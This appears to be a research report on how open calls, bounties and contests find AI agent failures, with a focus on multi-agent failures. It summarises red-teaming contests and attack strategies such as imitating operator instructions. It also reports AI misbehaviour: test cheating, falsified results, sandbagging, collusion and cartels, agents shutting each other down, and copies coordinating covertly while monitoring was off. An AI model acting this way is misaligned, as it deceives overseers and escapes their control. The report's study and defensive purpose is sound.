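When the researchers gave GPT-5 the most similar past reports, along with the reasons reviewers had rejected any of them, it caught 86% of the invalid reports about leaked information, up from 29% without these examples. But reviewers had accepted about 41% of the reports it called invalid. An open call that rejected submissions on this basis could throw out the unusual ones its organizers most want. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and newer models may do better.

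Novelty is harder to test than validity because there is no large set of multi-agent failures with agreed answers. The nearest evidence concerns research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety proposals as experienced researchers. Ten researchers scored AI-written proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other. Other researchers agreed with these preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and most others did about as well as chance.

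With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points, so even Fable 5's lead over chance is slim. Strong performance on general tests of AI agents didn't seem to help, since Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the best models on those tests but scored close to chance here.

An open call could easily repeat some of the models' errors. Baig and colleagues found that swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it, despite instructions not to. A model judging novelty might reward an entrant for following the call's wording closely. Organisers who use AI to compare submissions should at least run each comparison in both orders.

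AI judges may be better at deciding whether a failure is new than their results on TASTE suggest. Choosing the better of two proposals is partly subjective, whereas an experiment can often show whether two failures have the same cause. But TASTE kept only the clearest cases, and disputes about novelty will tend to involve less clear ones, which could make AI judges do worse.

Human judges aren't a reliable standard either. Before discussion, the researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time. Among those who felt strongly confident after discussion, agreement was 68%. Two judges in an open call could sort the reports independently, then discuss the ones they disagree on.

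AI seems more useful for running the tests that a judge needs. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) had models design experiments for eight open-ended AI research problems while a separate agent wrote the code. The best model, Opus 5.5, reached the same results as the best human expert with less than half as much computing and at about a thirtieth of the cost per run. The size of the computing saving is uncertain, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37 times, and the study did not test whether a model can recognise a new failure. But most of the work in the pricing case was replays and controls. An AI system could do those and find the most similar known failures, leaving people to decide whether the cause is new.

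## What open calls about AI agents have produced

Palisade Research and OpenAI have both run open calls for unknown failures. Other organisers either chose a failure in advance and counted how often people could cause it, or asked people to submit well-behaved agents and tested them in groups. So far, the clearest unexpected failure between agents comes from one of the contests for well-behaved agents.

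### Nine winners at Palisade

Turtayev and colleagues list eight criteria for Palisade's Misalignment Bounty. Three concerned how the public would react to a scenario, which had to be shareable, obviously threatening to a non-expert, and explainable in two or three sentences. The other five were novelty, genuine harm, realistic AI abilities, a plausible setting, and behaviour that arose without heavy prompting.

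The judges chose nine winners from 295 submissions.

| Winner | Prize | What the agent did | Other agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | $1,000 | Solved a puzzle with a forbidden script, then tried to delete the evidence | None |
| AI Evaluator | $500 | Released an AI it had been trying to destroy | One, scripted |
| Financial Audit | $500 | Loosened the definition of a suspicious payment to pass a check | None |
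| Performance Analyst | $500 | Falsified a measurement to get a higher score | None |
| o3 Number Guess | $250 | Read the secret number in a forbidden file and claimed to have searched for it | None |
| GPT-5 Number Guess | $250 | Wrote "SUCCESS" into the results file | None |
| Sandbagging | $250 | Gave two wrong answers on purpose so as not to look dangerous | None |
| System Maintenance Audit | $250 | Wrote to a forbidden folder to pass an audit | None |
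| Canary String | $250 | Carried on after finding a marker that required it to stop | A sub-agent was available, but there is no sign that it was used |

None of the nine depends on a second live agent.

These entries also cover few classes of failure. In seven of them, the agent cheats on a test or manipulates how someone checks its work. The two number-guessing entries use nearly the same instructions. Palisade had told entrants to avoid known cases such as cheating at chess, which also involves getting round the rules of a task. The judges therefore seem to have rewarded new instances and variants more than new classes. That suited Palisade, which wanted vivid examples to raise public awareness.

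The format probably discouraged entries with several agents. Palisade ran one agent in each packaged environment, usually for at most 20 steps, and according to most of the winning prompts, the environment had no access to outside networks. Entrants couldn't easily have called a commercial model from inside it to play a second agent, so a script was the obvious substitute. The sub-agent in Canary String suggests that at least some entrants could go beyond a script. The submissions are public, so anyone could look for failures between agents in the 286 that didn't win.

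Entrants could refine a scenario until the agent misbehaved, and Palisade didn't test variations of the prompts. The winning entries show that these failures can happen, but not how often.

### Ten prizes of $50,000

In August 2025, OpenAI offered much more money for finding unknown failures in gpt-oss-20b, a model it had just released for public download. The challenge ran on Kaggle, a website for data science contests. According to Turkmenportal, a news site, entrants had 21 days, each team of up to five people could submit one entry, and ten winning teams would receive $50,000 each.

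OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge drew more than 5,900 participants and over 600 entries, according to *Top 20 in OpenAI's Red-Teaming Challenge* (2025) by MCML, a German research centre. Even 600 teams of five would include only 3,000 people, so roughly half of the participants, and probably many more, never submitted anything.

OpenAI's prize pool was 133 times as large as Palisade's, but its call attracted only about twice as many entries. This is weak evidence about the effect of rewards, because OpenAI allowed one entry per team and the two calls were for different things.

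The choice of model should have made it cheap to study groups of agents. Infosecurity Magazine reported that gpt-oss-20b could run on most computers with 16 GB of memory, so an entrant could let several copies interact without paying for each call. Four of the entries that the organisers recognised give some idea of what people studied instead:

- **Attacks inside a group of agents:** Holistic AI, a company that sells AI governance software, and University College London won one of the ten prizes for comparing attacks on the model alone with attacks on the model at work in a six-agent system.
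- **Safety reasoning:** A top-20 team that included an MCML researcher studied weaknesses in guardrails that depend on the model's own reasoning.
- **Invented policy:** Charles Ye and a teammate found that the model could mistake made-up policy in a user's message for its own reasoning. Durner, in *Safety evaluation competition on OpenAI gpt-oss concluded*, describes this as a favourite from the closing workshop.
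- **Behaviour under evaluation:** Durner received an honourable mention for work on the model behaving differently when it seems to be under test.

The last three entries each concern a single model. Fifteen teams presented at the workshop, so these four entries are a small sample, and other winners may have studied interaction among agents.

The Holistic AI entry comes closest to a multi-agent failure. *Mind the Gap* (Wicaksono, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes the test system, an assistant that analyses an online shop's sales. One agent talks to the user, a manager writes the final report, and four specialists work under the manager. The researchers recorded a normal session and divided it into 29 steps, each a single call to the model. They then added attack text at individual steps and checked whether the model's response was harmful.

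Holistic AI (2025) attacked the model alone and succeeded with 15 of 38 harmful requests. It then retried 15 of the 23 failed requests within the recorded steps, and some succeeded. The company highlights the point where the main agent hands a task to another agent. It reports that an attack there worked 67% of the time but never worked on the model alone.

It's doubtful whether this failure needs a second agent. The model received a recording of the other agents' work, and none of them was running to respond. A single agent with the same long history and tools might fail the same way. Steps that involved tools were 24% more vulnerable than those that didn't, which suggests that tools account for part of the effect. A better test would let all six agents run after the attack and check whether the harm spread. The company lists such spread among the weaknesses it found, but the experiments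 in *Mind the Gap* attack one recorded step at a time.

Durner's *Kaggle OpenAI Red-Teaming Challenge* reports that results from the challenge varied greatly between companies hosting the model and between individual runs. Durner also corrected a chart in the original entry, where a wrong baseline had reversed the direction of an effect. The judges had honoured the entry with the mistake in it.

### Contests with a fixed target

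The security company Gray Swan has run the largest contests, and the organisers decided what counted as a failure before anyone entered. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025. The contest had 44 scenarios, each with a specified harmful result, such as an agent revealing someone else's medical records. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and over 62,000 of those attempts succeeded.

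An AI system judged each attempt first, and entrants could appeal to human experts. The $171,800 in prizes rewarded the number of successes, speed and being first to break a model. Entrants who found a method that worked therefore had good reason to reuse it in as many scenarios as possible.

The 44 scenarios and 22 models allow at most 968 combinations, so more than 98% of the 62,000 successes repeated a combination that somebody had already broken. Successful attacks also often used the same few strategies, such as imitating the operator's instructions or pretending that a new session had begun.

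Gray Swan then ran a smaller contest on prompt injection through emails, files and web pages. To succeed, an attack usually had to hijack the agent and leave no sign of this in the agent's reply to the user. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes, making 271,588 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios. They submitted 67,634 of these attempts for judging, and 8,648 succeeded.

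These totals exclude an attack as a copy only if its text, target model and scenario all matched those of another attack, so changing one word was enough for it to count again. In a sample of 2,679 successful attacks, Dziemian and colleagues found 63 that were almost the same. One person had submitted all 63 attacks, which worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

Dziemian and colleagues also had a language model label the strategies in each submission, grouped the labels into nearly 1,000 clusters and reduced these to 27 strategies. If each of the 27 counted as a separate class, at least 99.7% of the 8,648 successes would be repeats. All 27 are ways to carry out an attack that researchers had described by 2023.

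For every model, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, because nobody fixed the models during the contests and a successful method kept working. A search for new classes of failure should instead slow down as people use up the easy ones. For several models, the success rate rose sharply between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because someone discovered a good method and reused it, which can produce hundreds of successes from one discovery.

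Attack success rates in the second contest ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), argues that such differences can help people choose between models. It also says the contests are valuable because attackers keep changing their methods, which a fixed set of test questions can't capture.

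The second contest couldn't have revealed a failure between agents. Each scenario was a recorded conversation with a gap for the attacker's text, and one agent then took a single turn. No other agent was present to pass the attack on or respond to it. An organiser could use the same format to measure how easily agents collude, by asking entrants to make two agents do so in a simulated market.

### What the instructions leave out

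A call's instructions can limit its findings even if the organisers don't set a precise target. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and identified 13 ways their instructions differed, including length, examples and how precisely they named a risk. They argue that whoever writes the instructions largely decides in advance which harms the exercise can find.

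They used AI attackers to test the effect of how instructions are worded. They took the instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three types of harm at three levels of detail, which gave 45 sets. For example, the least detailed version might name physical harm, the next might name loss of life, and the most detailed might name a particular way of causing death. The same attacking model wrote 100 attacks from each set and tried them on five models, for a total of 22,500 attacks.

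Attacks succeeded more often with the least and most detailed instructions than with moderately detailed ones. Success rates were higher with examples of harm and lower with explicit definitions of harm. Feffer and colleagues found the same patterns with a more advanced model.

However, a higher success rate doesn't mean more kinds of failure, since instructions that name one specific harm may produce many successful attacks but nothing unexpected. None of the three types of harm involved interaction between agents. For a call about multi-agent failures, broad instructions are probably better, because they did as well as very detailed ones in these tests and don't tell people which failure to look for. The effect on human entrants could be different.

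### A failure nobody had asked for

The 2023 Melting Pot contest was an open call for agents that cooperate well. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) reports that it attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams, 23 of which reached the final evaluation. The prize pool was $10,000.

Each team trained groups of agents for four simulated worlds, including one where players had to share the work of cleaning up and another where they claimed territory. The agents then played 51 unfamiliar scenarios alongside bots that the organisers had built. A team's agents outnumbered the bots in some scenarios and were the minority in others. Each team's score was the average reward of its own agents.

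Many of the top teams' agents cooperated only with each other, although the organisers had expected agents to score well by cooperating with everyone. In the territory world, two agents from the same team killed the only bot and then shared the land. Trivedi and colleagues noticed this after the contest, when they watched recordings of the 12 best submissions and compared the agents' rewards with those of the bots. High-scoring teams had often left the bots badly off.

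This is collusion at the bot's expense, but it is harder to call a new class of failure. Before the contest, the organisers listed behaviours that each world might produce. They listed coalitions for the other three worlds but not for the territory world, so the killing is probably a new variant of something they already had in mind.

The contest's organizers hadn't expected teams to exploit the difference between their own agents and the bots. They had assumed that agents trained by trial and error wouldn't do so, and hadn't considered handwritten programs. The winning team wrote separate rules for each world, including ways to tell its own agents from the bots.

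Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, later analysed the scores alongside the kinds of cooperation each scenario required. The highest-scoring submissions were more likely to do well in scenarios that required no cooperation, while some lower-scoring agents were better at cooperating. The contest therefore also revealed a flaw in its own scoring, which the organisers might not have found without hundreds of people trying to win.

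### When strangers' agents meet

In the Melting Pot contest, agents from different teams never played each other. Each team's agents met only the organisers' bots, which were the same for everyone, so none of the 253 possible pairings among the 23 teams was tested.

The organisers planned a successor with agents built on language models. The Concordia contest followed in 2024 with a $10,000 prize, according to CBMM's *The Concordia Contest at NeurIPS 2024*. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted agents. All the agents ran on Gemma 2, a small model from Google, so that richer teams couldn't win by paying for a better one. The agents haggled over fruit, organised a strike, chose a pub with friends, negotiated an alliance between villages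 and competed in a reality show.

Again, the agents first faced characters created by the organisers. Only the best five or six teams (the report gives both numbers) went on to play each other.

Agents in the contest scored 0.43 on average on a scale from 0 to 1, and only five were clearly better than a simple baseline agent. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that required skills such as persuasion, negotiation or coordination. The organisers had labelled the scenarios with these skills before the contest began, so the results measured weaknesses the organisers already expected.

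Some of the agents also got distracted from their task or lost track of their goals, often because of the underlying model's limits. Such agents would probably fail alone too, so the low scores can't be counted as multi-agent failures without testing each agent on its own. Newer models would probably make fewer of these mistakes.

The Concordia contest would have had a much better chance of finding something unexpected if every team's agent had met every other. If a failure occurs in one pair of agents in 200, and pairs fail independently, the 10 or 15 pairs formed by five or six finalists have a 5% to 7% chance of revealing it. The 300 pairs formed by all 25 teams would have a 78% chance. That figure is only a rough guide because pairs aren't independent, since one unusual agent may cause trouble with everyone it meets or with nobody.

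Agents built by strangers are useful because their builders made different assumptions. One team may build an agent that waits for the other side to make an offer, which works well against the organisers' characters because they all speak first. If another team did the same, the two agents could wait forever. Each agent works with the partners its builder had in mind, so nobody would find this failure without pairing them.

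Full tournaments are practical, at least when the agents are ordinary programs. *Can Vibe Coding Beat Graduate CS Students?* (2025) describes one in which 57 programs, 40 written by AI and 17 by people, ran competing delivery companies. Each of the 1,596 pairs played 24 matches, 38,304 in total. Agents built on language models cost more to run because every move requires a model call, but an organiser could run each pair once and repeat only the matches with strange results.

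Some failures appear only when more than two agents interact, so testing agents in pairs misses them. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) tests nine kinds of negotiating software against each other. One agent had learned by trial and error in separate one-to-one negotiations. When it had to compete with rivals for scarce demand, the share of its negotiations that led to a match collapsed. The same type of agent avoided this collapse when it was trained against rivals, but it then failed for another reason.

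Neither of these tournaments was an open call, but organisers are now combining tournaments with open calls. RegenHub's *A public arena for AI coordination* announced a contest for June 2026 with five games, a $40,000 prize pool and plans for 1,000 or more agents. Teams would enter their own agents, which would play each other and carry their reputations from one game to the next. An agent could therefore punish another for breaking a promise in an earlier game, and groups of agents could learn to shut out newcomers. RegenHub also promised to publish all the data, so outsiders could look for failures the organisers missed.

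Someone has to look for these failures, but a team in such a contest earns nothing for reporting that its agent gets stuck with another team's, and nobody can watch 38,304 matches. Organisers could flag matches in which the players' combined reward was unusually low or one player did far worse than usual, and pay people to investigate them. In Melting Pot, comparing the agents' rewards with the bots' would have flagged the problem before anyone watched a recording.

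### Scores that reward spite

The way a contest ranks its entrants can also produce failures. Suppose two agents fish in a lake and each earns 10. One of them can spend 1 to cut the other's nets, which reduces the other's earnings by 5. Cutting the nets lowers the agent's score from 10 to 9 if the contest counts only its own earnings, but turns a tie into a lead of 4 if the contest counts its lead over the other agent.

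With more players, suppose that

*score = own earnings − average earnings of rivals*

An agent that gives up *c* to make one of its *r* rivals lose *d* changes its score by *d/r* − *c*. Cutting the nets raises the agent's score by 0.25 when it has four rivals, but lowers it by about 0.8 when it has 24. Spite is therefore most effective in small groups, although in a large contest it may still be worth harming whoever is just ahead.

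The Concordia contest ranked agents mainly by Elo, a chess rating system that measures how an agent does compared with others. Smith and colleagues chose it because raw scores from different scenarios weren't comparable. In the final stage, the teams' agents played in the same games, so an agent could in principle have improved its rating by lowering a rival's score. This wasn't possible in the first stage, when the teams' agents played in separate games.

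Counting only an agent's own earnings removes the incentive for harm that brings the agent no other benefit, but it doesn't prevent all harm. Melting Pot scored teams this way, and the agents that killed the bot presumably did so because they gained its land. Trivedi and colleagues recommend using several measures, including the effect on the other players.

If agents in a contest turn spiteful, organisers should rerun the match with the same agents and score each one only on its own earnings. If the spite disappears, the contest's ranking caused it. The result could still be worth reporting, because some real markets have rankings too. For example, a shopping website that puts its best-selling shop at the top of the page gives that shop's rivals a similar reason to harm it.

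### Ten million dollars for proposals

The largest open call on multi-agent safety funds research proposals rather than rewarding people for finding failures. *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) announced up to $10 million from Google DeepMind, Schmidt Sciences, the Cooperative AI Foundation and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, with support from Google.org. That maximum is more than 13 times the combined prize money of Palisade's contest, the gpt-oss-20b challenge, the two Gray Swan contests, Melting Pot and Concordia.

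Researchers could apply until 8 August for work in four areas:

- realistic test environments, such as virtual marketplaces
- how networks of agents behave and fail
- the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments
- ways to monitor groups of agents and limit the harm they cause

Google DeepMind expected to announce the recipients in autumn 2026.

Like a dedicated red team, grant recipients are paid whether or not they find a failure, so they can spend months building a market and running agents in it. But the call is open only at the application stage. A few selected teams then do the work, so the funders lose the chance that an unknown entrant will try something odd. Only part of the money will pay for finding failures, since the call also covers monitoring and infrastructure.

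The test environments could be the most useful result for later open calls, because most entrants can't build their own. If the funders required recipients to publish their environments, the next organiser could offer entrants a dozen to choose from.

The table applies the yield chain to these calls. Blank cells are unknown.

| Call | Submissions | Valid or rewarded | New classes | Multi-agent failures | Money |
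|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisade, 2025 | 295 | 9 rewarded | | 0 among winners | $3,750 |
| gpt-oss-20b, 2025 | Over 600 | 10 prizes | | 1 doubtful case | $500,000 |
| Gray Swan, 2025 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | | | $171,800 |
| Gray Swan, second contest | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | | 0 (one agent per scenario) | $40,000 |
| Melting Pot, 2023 | 23 teams in final | | | At least 1 | $10,000 |
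| Concordia, 2024 | 25 teams | | | | $10,000 |
| RegenHub, 2026 | | | | | $40,000 planned |
| Multi-agent safety call, 2026 | | | | | Up to $10 million |

Prize money came to about $3 per successful attack in the first Gray Swan contest and $5 in the second, compared with an average of $417 per Palisade winner and $50,000 per gpt-oss-20b winner. These amounts exclude the costs of judging and computing, and they aren't directly comparable because most of the Gray Swan attacks repeat known methods.

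The column for new classes is empty because the organisers counted prizes, successful attacks or scores instead. They could still fill much of it in. Palisade's 295 submissions are public, so two judges could sort the valid ones into classes and look up when someone first described each class. This might take a few weeks.

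## How known multi-agent failures came to light

Most well-documented failures among AI agents came to light because the people who found them had built the group of agents or could read its records. Ten cases published between 2024 and 2026 show how this happened and whether an entrant in an open call could have done the same. In each case, a second agent plausibly contributed to the failure, and a published account gives at least some idea of how the failure was found. The ten cases exclude contest results such as Melting Pot's.

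Known multi-agent failures are a biased sample because researchers mostly publish experiments that found something, companies choose which incidents to disclose, and some failures go unnoticed. Public reports also leave out much of what would explain an incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, point out that AI incident databases are voluntary and usually lack sensitive material, such as an agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before acting). That material may be the only evidence that one agent's behaviour depended on another's, so databases probably record some multi-agent failures as one agent's mistake.

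The number of cases from each method is also a poor measure of how good the method is, because researchers have run many experiments on groups of agents, while there have been hardly any open calls for failures between agents.

### Experiments that began with a suspicion

Fish and colleagues, who found price collusion between language models, knew what to look for because economists had already seen it in Q-learning programs. They first tested several models as the only seller in a market and chose the version of GPT-4 that did best. In December 2023 and January 2024, they ran a two-seller market 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. The first set repeated that long-run profit was the priority, while the second mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually brings more sales. Prices were much higher with the first set.

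To find the cause, the researchers then studied the plans the agents wrote after each round, which contained 88,419 sentences over the 42 runs. Only 239 sentences mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers went back to an early round, replaced one agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let the agent choose its price again. They did this with three such sentences, for both agents, at 12 early rounds in each of the 42 runs, for a total of 3,024 changes. The resulting prices were substantially higher than the original ones.

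Fish and colleagues work at Harvard and Penn State, so outsiders found this failure. They needed only commercial access to the models, and they could read every plan because they had built the agents. But they also had research support from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and enough knowledge of economics to recognise and measure collusion, and few bounty hunters would have both.

Other researchers have since looked for collusion between different kinds of participant. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which a shopping platform and its sellers independently learn strategies that together exploit the biases of customers' AI shopping agents. The platform and the sellers aren't competing on price, so the threat of a price war is unlikely to be the cause, and this could be a separate class of failure.

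A team at Microsoft started with broader questions about how agents would behave in a market. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Magentic Marketplace*, simulated up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, each with its own agent. A customer might want a particular dish and outdoor seating, for example. The customer's agent had to search for restaurants, question their agents, compare offers and pay. The researchers scored each purchase as

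*customer's gain = value × fit − price*

Fit is 1 if the order meets every requirement and 0 otherwise. A customer who pays $18 for a suitable meal worth $40 to them gains $22. An unsuitable meal at the same price loses them $18, which is worse than buying nothing.

The best models came close to the highest possible total gain when the search returned only good matches. But all the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave response speed a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. Customers' total gain also fell when the number of search results rose from 3 to 100, by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4.

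It's doubtful whether this bias toward the first offer is a multi-agent failure. A tester could replace the restaurants' agents with scripts that send offers at different times, and the customer's agent would probably still take the first one. The failure would clearly need more than one agent if the restaurants' agents learned to respond faster with worse offers.

An outsider could also have run this experiment, but would first have had to build a market to run it in. That was probably a lot of work, since the Microsoft paper has 24 authors. The team has published the environment's code, so the next person to look for failures in it can skip most of that work.

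### Reading the records of agents at work

For *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and their co-authors (2025) collected records from seven popular multi-agent systems, covering more than 200 tasks, without looking for any particular failure. Six expert annotators read the records and sorted the failures into 14 types, a list called MAST. The researchers then had a language model apply the list to more records.

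An agent working alone can produce some of the 14 failure types, such as repeating a step or disobeying its instructions. Ignoring another agent's input requires a second agent, though the cause may still lie entirely in the agent that ignores it.

The systems in MAST also limited what the annotators could find, because the agents in each one shared a workspace and an orchestrator, a program that directs their work. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures among agents that have different owners and keep their information private. Some have no counterpart in MAST, such as an agent never discovering that another agent has the ability it needs. Three of MAST's failure types, including the loss of a shared conversation history, don't occur in this setting.

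More annotators would not have found all the missing failures, because some can happen only when agents have separate owners. An open call that used MAST's seven systems would have missed those failures too, however many people entered.

Reading records is probably the easiest of these methods to open to the public. Cemri and Pan's team published its dataset, so anyone can look for failures that the annotators missed. An organiser could publish new records and pay for any new classes of failure found in them, and entrants would not have to pay to run the agents themselves.

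### Six agents and twenty researchers

The study most like an open call took place in February 2026. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six agents with email accounts, file storage, access to the chat service Discord and the ability to run commands on their own virtual machines. Four used the model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers invited everyone in their laboratory and interested collaborators to try to break the agents in any way they liked. Twenty people took part over two weeks.

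They found at least ten significant security breaches, and the paper describes eleven cases in detail. Most involve one agent and a person. Four involve other agents, but in one of these the agents did well, as one taught another how to download research papers. The other three were failures:

- **A long conversation:** A researcher told two agents to reply to each other's messages. They continued for about an hour, using computing time that their owner hadn't agreed to, before they stopped by themselves.
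- **Altered rules:** A researcher who didn't own one of the agents persuaded it to adopt a set of rules, then changed them. The agent tried to get other agents to shut down, and it shared the rules with another agent although nobody had asked it to.
- **A false accusation:** An agent sent an invented accusation against a named person to its entire mailing list, and tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. This test took place after the two weeks.

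Only the first failure clearly needs a second agent. In the second failure, a single agent accepted the altered rules, but the rules could spread only because other agents were there to receive them. The false accusation also reached people directly, so it would have caused harm even without other agents.

The hour-long conversation began with a false alarm. An owner saw two agents replying to each other, panicked and took one of them down, but a person had been prompting them every few messages. The researchers liked the idea and made four attempts to create a real loop. In the first, an agent checked its files for about three minutes and then sensibly stopped. Only the fourth produced the long conversation. A bounty program would have rejected the original report as invalid, and its author would have had little reason to try four more times.

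People outside the laboratory noticed another case before the researchers did. One of the agents, Ash, had disabled its own email program to protect a secret and then posted about it on Moltbook. The next day, acquaintances told the researchers that somebody else's agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for stealing credentials. The listing had no consequences, but the researchers couldn't have found it by testing only their own six agents.

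Twenty people working full time for two weeks would make 40 person-weeks. The real figure was probably much lower because participation was voluntary, though setting up the agents also took a lot of work. Shapira and colleagues weren't trying to measure how often the failures occur. They gave the agents more freedom than recommended by the developers of OpenClaw, the underlying software. They also let strangers talk to the agents, which the developers advise against. A company could reject reports from such a set-up as misuse of its product.

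### Letting AI do the searching

*Kaleidoscopic Teaming in Multi Agent Simulations* (2025) describes an automated search. The researchers created 100 agents of eight types, such as finance, food and science agents, and gave them 32 tools. Each round of the search has five steps:

1. A program picks one or more agents at random.
2. An attacking model, the "kaleidoscope", writes a scenario that the agents can carry out with their tools. If there are several agents, they have to cooperate or compete.
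3. Another model decides whose turn it is and what that agent should believe or feel. The scenario ends after ten interactions at most.
4. Several models judge how safely each agent behaved, on a scale from −2 to 2. The agent's final score is the lowest one it receives.
5. A further model summarises each agent's strengths and weaknesses, which the attacking model uses to write later scenarios.

The researchers tried two attacking models on four target models. They also compared three ways of writing scenarios: without seeing earlier ones, with all the earlier ones and their scores, and with separate lists of successes and failures and an instruction to imitate the successes. Each of the 24 combinations ran for 100 rounds. The share of scenarios in which at least one agent behaved unsafely ranged from 7% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 96% for an older Mistral model.

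Scenarios with several agents always produced a higher share than scenarios with one. The researchers suggest that agents may behave less safely when they interact, but simple arithmetic could also explain the difference. Suppose every agent behaves unsafely 20% of the time, whatever the others do. A scenario with one agent then has a 20% chance of containing an unsafe agent, while a scenario with three has a chance of

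*1 − 0.8³ = 49%*

A fairer test would compare how often the same agent behaves unsafely alone and in a group, using tasks of similar difficulty.

Imitating past successes also made one attacking model's scenarios more repetitive. The researchers measured how much the scenarios' wording overlapped, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Nova Lite, a small Amazon model, the overlap was about 0.6 without earlier scenarios to imitate and 0.72 to 0.85 with them. For DeepSeek R1, a stronger reasoning model, it stayed between 0.31 and 0.40. A better attacking model may therefore avoid some of the repetition seen in human contests, although two scenarios with different wording can still reveal the same failure.

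One of the researchers checked 50 scenarios by hand and agreed with about 91% of the judges' decisions. But the judges scored only how harmful each agent was, not whether a failure was new or needed a second agent, so it is unknown how many new multi-agent failures this search found. Judges who score agents one at a time might also miss price collusion, because each agent seems to be doing its job well.

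Anyone who can pay for the models could run a search like this. Entrants in an open call will probably use similar methods, and the stronger models available now should write better scenarios than the models in the study did.

### What developers and government testers noticed

Three incidents since September 2025 involved groups of agents and real targets. Anderson reviewed them for the Cooperative AI Foundation in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026).

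In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected suspicious activity on its service, which turned out to be a hacking group using several Claude agents for espionage. It investigated for about ten days and published a report in November. Each agent did only part of the work, so the harm was hard to see in any one agent's activity. Anthropic could compare activity across the whole campaign, while a target could see only the attack on its own systems. The agents may not have needed to interact, because the hackers could perhaps have passed work between separate conversations by hand.

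**Coordination between test runs.** On 4 August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's Mythos 5. The model had pressured the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in different test runs, which should have been independent, had also coordinated through public code repositories and used accounts that other copies had created. The maintainer could have reported a pushy contributor but could not have known about the test runs.

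The next day, OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference that OpenAI's agents had secretly coordinated during an attack on Hugging Face. The agents were taking cybersecurity tests and were trying to get the answers. They set up a hidden message board to share what they had learned, and in at least one case an agent cited the others' behaviour as a reason to continue. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests. It once cleared the message board without noticing the board was there, and the agents later set it up again.

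Anderson gives the date of OpenAI's talk but doesn't say who first noticed the coordination. Hugging Face could have spotted an intruder in its systems, but it would have needed OpenAI's records to learn that the agents were encouraging each other. Anderson thinks agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat, so the group may have made existing misbehaviour worse instead of causing it.

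These incidents are hard to classify as new or known because, as Anderson points out, researchers including Hammond and colleagues had predicted such failures. If a prediction counts as a discovery, none of the three is a new kind of failure, even though they are among the most serious cases on record. An open call could avoid this problem by paying separately for the first real example of a predicted failure.

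Anthropic has also reported two failures from simulations and experiments. In Vending Bench Arena, a simulation of competing vending machine businesses, Claude formed illegal cartels and threatened its rivals. In the other case, Anthropic told several agents to convert the same code into different programming languages. The agents often tried to shut each other down, and some used increasingly aggressive malware.

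An outsider with access to Claude could have found both failures, but Anthropic could also investigate why the cartels formed. It blamed training meant to make Claude better at business and harder for other agents to exploit, and the behaviour disappeared when it left this training out of a later model, Opus 4.8. No outsider could have run that test, so open calls should pay entrants without requiring them to explain a failure's origin in training.

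### Which cases were within an outsider's reach

The table groups the ten cases by how they came to light. "Outsider" means someone without special access from the developer. Cells are blank where the information is unknown.

| Route | Failure | Found or reported by | Effort | Could an outsider have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned experiment | Price collusion | Three academics | 42 main runs | Yes, outsiders did |
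| Planned experiment | Bias towards the first offer | Microsoft team | 24 authors, five runs per test | Yes |
| Planned experiment | Sabotage over shared code | Anthropic | | Yes |
| Simulation | Vending machine cartels | Anthropic | | Yes, but not the cause |
| Reading records | MAST's 14 types | University-led team | Six annotators, over 200 tasks | Yes, outsiders did |
| Open-ended testing | Long conversation and altered rules | Invited researchers | 20 people, two weeks | Yes, outsiders did |
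| Automated search | Unsafe behaviour in groups | Research team | 2,400 scenarios | Yes |
| Monitoring | Spying campaign | Anthropic | About ten days to investigate | Only single attacks |
| Official testing | Coordination between test runs | UK AI Security Institute | | Only the pressure on the maintainer |
| Company's own tests | Attack on Hugging Face | OpenAI | | Only the intrusion |

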